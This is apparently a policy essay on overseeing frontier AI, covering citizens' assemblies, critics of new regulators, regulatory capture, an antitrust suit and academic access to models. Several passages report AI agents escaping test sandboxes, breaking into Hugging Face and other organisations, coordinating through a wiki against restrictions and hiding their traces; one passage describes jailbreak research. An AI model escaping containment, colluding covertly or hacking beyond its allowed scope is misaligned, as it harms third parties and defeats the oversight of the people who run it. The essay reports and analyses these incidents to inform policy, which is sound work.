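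The French climate convention had a far broader task. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens looked for fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The citizens made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit.

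Parliament weakened many of the convention's other proposals in the climate law of August 2021. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, and the ban eventually covered only three routes. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses could not agree on the wording. In early 2021, the convention's members gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

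The difference probably had more to do with what followed the discussions than with their quality. Ireland could change its constitution only by referendum, so voters got a clear question and the final say. In France, the members depended on a president's promise and gave parliament a long list of proposals to choose from. Irish governments have ignored assemblies too. In 2013, an earlier convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but no referendum followed.

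A global assembly on AI would be in a weaker position than the French convention, because there is no world parliament to receive its proposals. The 2021 global climate assembly presented its declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but governments were free to ignore it. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes plans for a permanent successor, which would also start with climate change.

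### Who would steer the members

Most citizens know little about frontier AI, so the people who brief them could decide the result. One American proposal, in Tech Policy Press's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would have 100 citizens choose among "constitutions", documents that set out the principles an AI model should follow. Experts from government and industry would compile the citizens' training materials, and the frontier companies would supply some of the constitutions. The citizens could not write their own, so they might end up choosing one written by a company.

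Assemblies can limit this by letting opposing sides brief the members and letting members call their own witnesses. However, publicity could influence whom the members call. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, encourages scientists who worry about AI safety to speak in public so that future members might think of inviting them. The post insists on transparency, but AI companies could run the same kind of campaign with far more money.

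Members don't always follow expert opinion, however. Many economists consider carbon taxes the cheapest way to cut emissions, but the French convention did not propose raising the country's carbon tax. Its members started work less than a year after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax.

Another objection, from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that an assembly asks everyone else to defer to a few people whom they did not elect and cannot remove. Ireland avoided this by letting the whole electorate confirm the decision in a referendum. But a referendum on AI would give AI companies a reason to influence voters, and they have unusually good tools for it. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes how political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

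### Too slow for AI?

The Irish took about two years to get from the first meeting of their citizens' assembly on abortion to a law, and the French took nearly as long. The 40 members of a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI themselves worried that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", according to their report, published by the Swiss technical university EPFL.

Taiwan has shown that a narrower question can take much less time. In 2024 the government wanted to stop fraudulent online advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. It sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, and Tang says organisers chose 447 volunteers who matched the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and an idea could go further only if the person proposing it persuaded the rest of the group. AI systems then combined the groups' ideas, which Tang says would usually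 take human facilitators a week. By July, parliament had passed a law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for each advertisement.

Taiwan's government already wanted to act against fraud, which hardly anyone defends. An assembly on the pace of AI development would face far stronger opposition. Even Taiwan's process took months, so it would have been too slow to decide whether to shut down a model during an attack.

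### Scientists state the risk, citizens set the limit

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies judge which goals matter and how much risk society should bear for them, but not diagnose urgent technical incidents. Scientists would first publish what they know about the dangers and how sure they are. Citizens would set a risk limit, the legislature would write it into law, and a regulator would apply it to each model. This way, the assembly could take several months without delaying every release.

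Britain tried something similar with nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector asked the safety regulator to publish the level of risk it considered tolerable, so that people could debate it. In 1988 the regulator proposed that a plant should expose no member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. Officials chose that limit, but a citizens' assembly could have chosen one from the same evidence.

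Frontier AI lacks evidence of that quality. Without a reliable estimate of the pandemic risk from AI, a regulator could not tell whether a model exceeded a limit of one in 10,000. Citizens could more usefully decide what should happen when the experts are unsure. They could choose a medicines-style licence, which puts the burden of proof on the company, or the more permissive rule in Anthropic's framework. They could also set stricter rules for models whose weights a company wants to publish.

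A national assembly also has an advantage over a global one here. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent UK assembly on AI and society. Parliament could commit in advance to vote on the assembly's rule by a fixed date and to explain any changes in writing. A permanent assembly could also revise the rule as the evidence improved, while the regulator kept applying the current one.

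## The case against new oversight bodies

Some critics of new oversight bodies think people exaggerate the danger, some think existing law already covers it, and others fear that an overseer would harm competition. Most accept some kind of oversight, and one signed the evaluators' letter of 18 September.

### LeCun on leaky sandboxes

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He has long argued that governments should regulate AI products and leave research alone. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blames the July break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's sandboxes, which he calls "leaky and horribly designed". He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He considers such incidents "totally preventable" and thinks many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

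He is largely right about the security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. His claim that the agents only followed instructions is harder to accept. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model in a Google test got into three real companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. His description fits that test, but it fits OpenAI's agents less well, since some of them used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so.

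Even if every incident was an engineering failure, someone has to make the company do the engineering. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its sandboxes. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training a second time.

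Supporters of oversight reply that aviation regulators exist to prevent engineering failures. Aircraft have no intentions, but they still crash because of faulty parts, poor maintenance and human error, and regulators make companies take precautions they might skip when in a hurry. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, recently resigned and wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

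LeCun doesn't believe in the danger that a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent, so his diagnosis is a reason to reject the ban, but hardly a reason to reject containment standards. If AI companies build bad sandboxes, a body that sets sandbox standards would be useful, and the October signatories asked for roughly that.

### Virkkunen on the law Europe already has

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The EU argues that the Act makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

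Virkkunen does not oppose international oversight. In another interview that week, she called for international safety rules and predicted that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon reconsider, according to InternetUA's *The EU wants stricter rules for artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Commission had already joined September's call for UN members to explore an international body.

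Her claim about the Act depends on whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but they escaped by accident, so the definition fits their case poorly. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

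The EU is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warns that a company threatened with a market ban could say it had fixed the fault, or had shut the model down and switched to another. The AI Office also has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

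Virkkunen has a good case against a second European agency. Clarifying the exemption and hiring more staff would probably achieve more. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to give the AI Office more money, expertise and political backing. Virkkunen's argument is much weaker outside Europe, because the Act protects people there only if a company changes its practices worldwide to comply.

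### Sacks on who gains from strict rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar", now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet and that would eliminate start-ups and open models. In March he said the company wanted a "permissioning regime" in Washington for chips and models, according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

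In August, Sacks objected to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such constraint (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". He says that developers are responsible for making AI safe and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

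His argument assumes that strict rules burden small companies more than large ones. They often do, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. For example, an audit programme costing $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million a year, but about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at $65 billion in August.

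Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training cost. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue, as in California, the same programme would cost a covered company at most 4% of its revenue. Start-ups would be exempt, but a mid-sized company trying to catch up with the leaders would still spend a larger share of its revenue on the programme than they would.

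Sacks also infers from Anthropic's support for strict rules that the company wants to shut out rivals, but the evidence for this is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a less strict version. If strict rules reliably shut out rivals, OpenAI would have had much the same reason to want them. The consumer group Public Citizen makes nearly the opposite accusation, that AI companies blocked regulation and then warned of cyberattacks (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)).

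Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says Sacks has extensive AI investments and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. But a rule can protect large companies whatever its author intended. Supporters of regulation can share this concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules for AI but doesn't want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI.

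Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This reply is weak because adding a label takes far less time than a safety review. A deadline for the regulator would better address the complaint about queues.

### How companies capture a regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. A rule can be worth billions to a few companies, so they have reason to lobby for it, supply the regulator with information and offer its officials jobs. Each member of the public loses only a little and seldom follows the details, so the regulator hears mostly from the industry and can come to see problems as the industry does.

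Regulatory capture can keep out newcomers, as Sacks fears. Until the late 1970s, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes between states. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and approved none. But the board controlled routes and fares, and a new airline could not enter the market simply by proving it was safe.

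Capture can also make a regulator too lenient towards a company it knows well. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees did this work and managed them. It had about 1,500 of them while developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

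Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor showed it pointing too high. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots needed to know did not know about that change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

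A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. Twenty-four days before the first crash, President Trump signed a law that manufacturers had lobbied for, which made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work.

Even a partly captured regulator can be better than none. In the nine years before April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a large American airline. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but it required the agency to approve each of them and prohibited their managers from interfering with that work.

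An AI regulator could make either mistake, shutting out newcomers or going easy on the leaders. Several design choices would make both less likely.

| Route to capture | Design that reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms can't afford to comply | Exempt firms below a revenue or spending threshold | Mid-sized firms bear a heavier burden than the leaders |
| The agency relies on the companies' own accounts | Give it access power and enough staff to repeat some tests | Companies can pay those staff far more |
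| Companies choose or employ the people who check them | Have a public body assign evaluators and pay them from a common pool | Few evaluators are qualified |
| Officials hope for jobs in the industry | Require a waiting period before they can take one | Recruiting experts becomes harder |
| The leading companies help write the rules | Publish drafts and invite comments from smaller firms and open-model developers | Large companies can afford more lawyers |

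These measures do not remove the main reason to capture an agency, which is the value of its decisions. A company that controlled a body with the power to approve releases could keep a rival off the market. It would gain little from controlling a body that only collects incident reports, except some protection from embarrassment. Sacks's argument is therefore much stronger against approval power than against reporting or access. Favouritism can also occur without a statute, as when the White House showed its unpublished review framework only to selected companies.

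### What would happen to open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are among the main competitors of the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. In July the Chinese open model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. PPC Land counts 77 signatories, including Google and OpenAI.

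Anthropic did not sign. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He concedes that a ban would protect companies like his from competition but says this was never his goal. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The same test would still be harder for open models to pass. Because nobody can recall published weights, a regulator would have to ask for more proof of safety before an open model's release than before a closed one's. That extra caution has a sound safety reason, but it would help companies with closed models.

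Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

A regulator that watched only the frontier companies would miss some of the danger. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) that adapts its strategy from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent incident reporting to cover open models and AI agents too. Reporting would be a much lighter burden than approval and would leave the models available.

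### The antitrust suit

The frontier companies can't easily slow down by private agreement either. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to.

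American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement and did not merely express the same opinion in public. They will also have to show that subscribers lost something as a result.

Concern for safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

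The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Supreme Court rulings generally protect competitors who lobby the government together. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

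The suit is awkward for opponents of regulation because if rivals cannot legally agree to slow down, and none will do it alone, only a government can make them. Even the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. But the plaintiffs have identified a real drawback of slowing down, which would also apply if a government limited the pace of development. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the leading companies would face less pressure to improve.

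### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, make the most developed case against controlling how companies build models. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species that people must contain. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm, instead of restricting who can build powerful AI.

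Fraudulent emails are one of their examples. A model asked for a persuasive message usually can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. An email filter has more information, because it can check the sender and any suspicious links, and it works no matter which model wrote the message. Licensing could also leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so that a flaw in one would affect many people. Existing regulators already supervise many uses of AI, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.

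This approach works best if harm occurs mainly after release, when a filter or a sector regulator can catch it. But the summer's incidents happened during testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in September that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

They stand by their view that AI's dangers will appear gradually enough for society to respond. They point out that the agents drew wide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That is encouraging, but investigators are more likely to find the agents that hide badly. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face break-in, other AI developers discovered similar incidents that they had missed or not disclosed.

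Kapoor and Narayanan now want more investment in controlling agents, standards for how AI companies organise themselves, and legal liability for what their agents do. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Liability suits a break-in of that size because the victim can identify the damage and OpenAI can pay for it.

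Liability would do less to deter a company from risking a catastrophe than from risking smaller harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about 6% of that.

Supporters of a new regulator can also ask who would write and check the standards for AI companies. A banking regulator can tell a bank to defend itself against AI agents, but it has no right to inspect the sandbox those agents escaped from. Kapoor and Narayanan's revised position seems to need an overseer with some power to set standards and get access to AI companies, even if that overseer is an existing agency.

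Narayanan's signature on the evaluators' letter fits that position. Embedded evaluators would find out how companies control their models without deciding who may build models. Their findings could help governments prepare for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

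## Whether university scientists have the access, expertise and independence to check AI companies

Embedded evaluators, scientific panels and regulators all need experts who do not work for AI companies, and universities are the obvious place to find them. University scientists can test the models companies release and judge evidence that others collect. But few can study the inside of a frontier model, most new AI specialists go into industry, and many of those who stay in universities have industry ties.

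### What outsiders can see of a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its working notes. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can study all the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

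Testers with deeper access are less likely to miss a danger. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be unable to help, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. A tester who can retrain the model can remove the refusals and find out which.

Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, limited information that they often cannot verify, and only days to do the work. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had invited both organisations, whereas a professor without an invitation normally has to wait for a model's public release.

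The public version of an AI model can differ from the company's most capable one. In June, Anthropic offered its Mythos 5 model only to vetted companies and gave everyone else Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards. If a request to Fable looked dangerous, the safeguards switched the user to an older, weaker model, according to Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt. A scientist studying cyberattacks could easily have measured the older model rather than Fable.

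Open-weight models give university scientists white-box access without anyone's permission, and what they learn sometimes applies to closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, several of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used open models to find strings of characters that made a model answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. This method can expose a weakness that models share, but it can't show what a company's unreleased model can do.

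Companies have reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks by letting testers work through a controlled interface, without copying the weights, and read sensitive documents on site. That would take up company staff's time, and it would be awkward for a university laboratory, where a doctoral student may leave for a rival company the following year.

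European law offers a possible model for a right of access. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national authorities have been able to demand internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. The EU's AI Act gives university scientists no similar right to examine a frontier model unless the Commission appoints them. Without such a right, scientists depend on access that a company can withdraw. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and many academic projects on social media stopped.

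### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Even testing a public model can break its developer's terms of use. Many safety tests involve "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into doing something its developer has forbidden. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow jailbreaking, even to look for threats to national security. Researchers who broke these terms risked losing their accounts or being sued. In July 2023, several of the companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

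American law adds to the uncertainty. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted material, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from the DMCA. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the decision as partly favourable, because the Office indicated that several common testing techniques might not violate the DMCA. Other techniques still might, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act remains a risk. Researchers looking for ordinary software flaws are safer, since the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge them if they act in good faith.

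In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and campaigners asked AI companies to remove the threat of lawsuits and account suspensions for independent research. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, the paper behind their letter, proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith, public-interest research, provided that researchers follow the accepted rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The Knight First Amendment Institute's version would require researchers to protect users' privacy and avoid causing harm.

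A company can't always tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. If it must leave an account open while someone extracts instructions for a weapon, the harm may come before anyone checks that person's credentials. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes protecting only people who follow established good practice, and ensuring that victims still have someone to sue. These limits are sensible for the most dangerous tests. For research on bias or false medical advice, vetting people in advance would mostly keep out scientists the company does not know.

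A safe harbour would place little burden on companies and would help many university scientists. But it would protect only the research they can already do. It would not let them see a model's internal workings or how a company uses the model before release.

### Public computing

Academic AI laboratories have far less computing power than AI companies, and academics often complain about it. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed a small sample of 50 academic researchers in 2024. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower, and only about 10% could use Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip.

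In January 2023 an American government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is roughly the cost of developing one leading model. A year later the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers and credits donated by companies. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and related subjects, so even the public programme depended partly on the firms that researchers might want to examine.

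Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips and serves researchers across the country. At the time, one company, xAI, had about 200,000 in its Colossus data centre in Memphis, roughly 37 times as many.

The shortage of computing power limits some kinds of checking more than others. Testing a closed model takes little university computing power, because the model runs on the company's machines. Studying or retraining a large open model takes much more, and reproducing a frontier training run is out of reach. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks governments to fund public computing, and asks mathematical organisations and non-profit research funders to support laboratories that are financially independent of industry. Both would make academics less reliant on company gifts, but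 neither would give them access to model weights that a company keeps secret.

### Where AI specialists go

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2024, 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022 and 20% took jobs in universities. In 2011, the shares were about 41% each.

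"Industry" includes banks, carmakers and small start-ups, so most of these graduates may not work on frontier AI. Universities also keep producing new specialists. But they lack people who have recently trained a very large model, because hardly anyone does that outside a company. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

Established researchers also move to companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions go on to industry. A university may therefore find that the person best qualified to check a company's training methods now works for that company.

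### Can mathematicians see the pace for themselves?

The Oxford mathematician Ben Green argues that mathematicians do not need inside access to see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of AI development is worrying, and that they can perhaps see this better than other scientists. The Royal Society letter goes further and treats that speed as a reason to take warnings about AI's other dangers seriously.

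The claim about speed is sound, since mathematicians can judge a proof without a company's help. The Fields medallists, whose main complaint was different, agree in the declaration Tao published that AI models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

Even so, mathematicians mainly see the successes companies announce. They usually don't know how many problems a model failed to solve, how much its developers helped or what the attempt cost. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* complained in June that companies often present results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. Mathematicians can partly make up for this by testing released models on their own unpublished problems.

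Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence of other dangers. Computers can check formal proofs automatically, so developers can train a model on a practically unlimited number of problems with feedback on every attempt. Most work has no such automatic check, so progress in mathematics may run well ahead of progress elsewhere. The Leiden drafters warned against treating mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning.

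Their warning applies less to hacking. As in mathematics, a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so developers can train models to hack in much the same way. By contrast, testing a biological weapon design requires someone to grow the organism in a laboratory and wait for the result. The speed of progress in mathematics is therefore a better guide to the danger of cyberattacks than to that of engineered pandemics.

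The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion to Green's with a different argument. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have named signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites together, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar ones. Now that both have happened, he has no patience with people who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for.

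He is right that sceptics should not keep changing the test. But the old signs don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and outsiders could check only one of them independently. They can read the proofs of the solved problems, but they depend on what the companies and METR have disclosed about the escapes.

### Who is an authority on AI risk?

Timothy Gowers, the Fields medallist who refused to sign the September declaration, is frank that his standing in mathematics taught him little about AI risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says it would not be hard to be more expert than he is. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, but it never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably because he had offered little more than beginners' objections that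 people in the field had long had answers to.

Gowers nevertheless thinks mathematicians have useful training. He has joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal this summer and announcing that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Mathematicians might provide a better theory for discussing the risks, but Tsimerman accepts that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

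Computer security specialists can claim more authority, but on a narrower subject. They build and attack sandboxes for a living, so they are well placed to judge whether one will contain a model, though their training doesn't equip them to predict whether a future model will try to get out.

Machine-learning researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so their expertise does not settle the question. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton consider extinction a serious possibility, while Yann LeCun does not. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting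 other events, put it at 0.38%.

In the same tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6% and 2.3% on average, respectively. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought it unlikely, but the specialists were closer, which is modest evidence for the value of expertise.

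An overseer would do better to choose experts for each question than to look for a general authority on AI risk. It could ask security researchers about a sandbox, virologists about a pathogen and statisticians about the design of a test. It should consult several people who disagree about whether a very capable model would resist human control.

### How much AI research companies pay for

Estimates of industry's share of AI research depend on what researchers count. Gnewuch and Ruas checked which funders authors acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because some authors don't acknowledge their funders. The sample omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences,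 because the database did not cover it.

The share is much larger if one counts authors who work for companies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Nearly 28% had at least one industry author, and in 2024 more than a third did. Fewer than 3% had only industry authors, so most of the industry papers were collaborations with academics.

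Gnewuch and Ruas also classed 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with no funding. This may be because companies pick better projects or provide more computing power. Neither count measures whether a company's money changed what scientists found.

### What the money does to results

The best evidence on whether company funding affects research findings comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, but they did not score worse on the usual checks for sound methods. Even when its trials are well run, a company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a weak alternative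 or by not publishing disappointing results.

The effect may be larger in nutrition. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as independent ones to reach a conclusion that favoured the funder.

Technology companies can influence science without asking anyone to cheat. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods or interests already suit it and then leaves them alone. The researchers stay honest, but they publish more and win promotion sooner than colleagues without the money, so the field gradually drifts towards the company's view.

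Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta's researchers of using a looser statistical standard for Facebook's benefits than for its harms. One study found that leaving the platform before the 2020 election reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The researchers treated the result as insignificant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested, although it would have passed the standard used in a separate study of well-being. Statisticians recommend that correction, so the example does not prove bad faith, but it shows how much can depend on choices that the company's own scientists make.

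In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half the papers had such an author, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed the tie. Among papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Companies were also linked to more research on why users share false news than on how platform design affects society.

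These papers are about social media, but the same companies or their sister firms build frontier AI, and scientists depend on them for data in both fields. Nobody has yet measured the effect of funding on AI safety findings as carefully as Lundh and colleagues did for drug studies.

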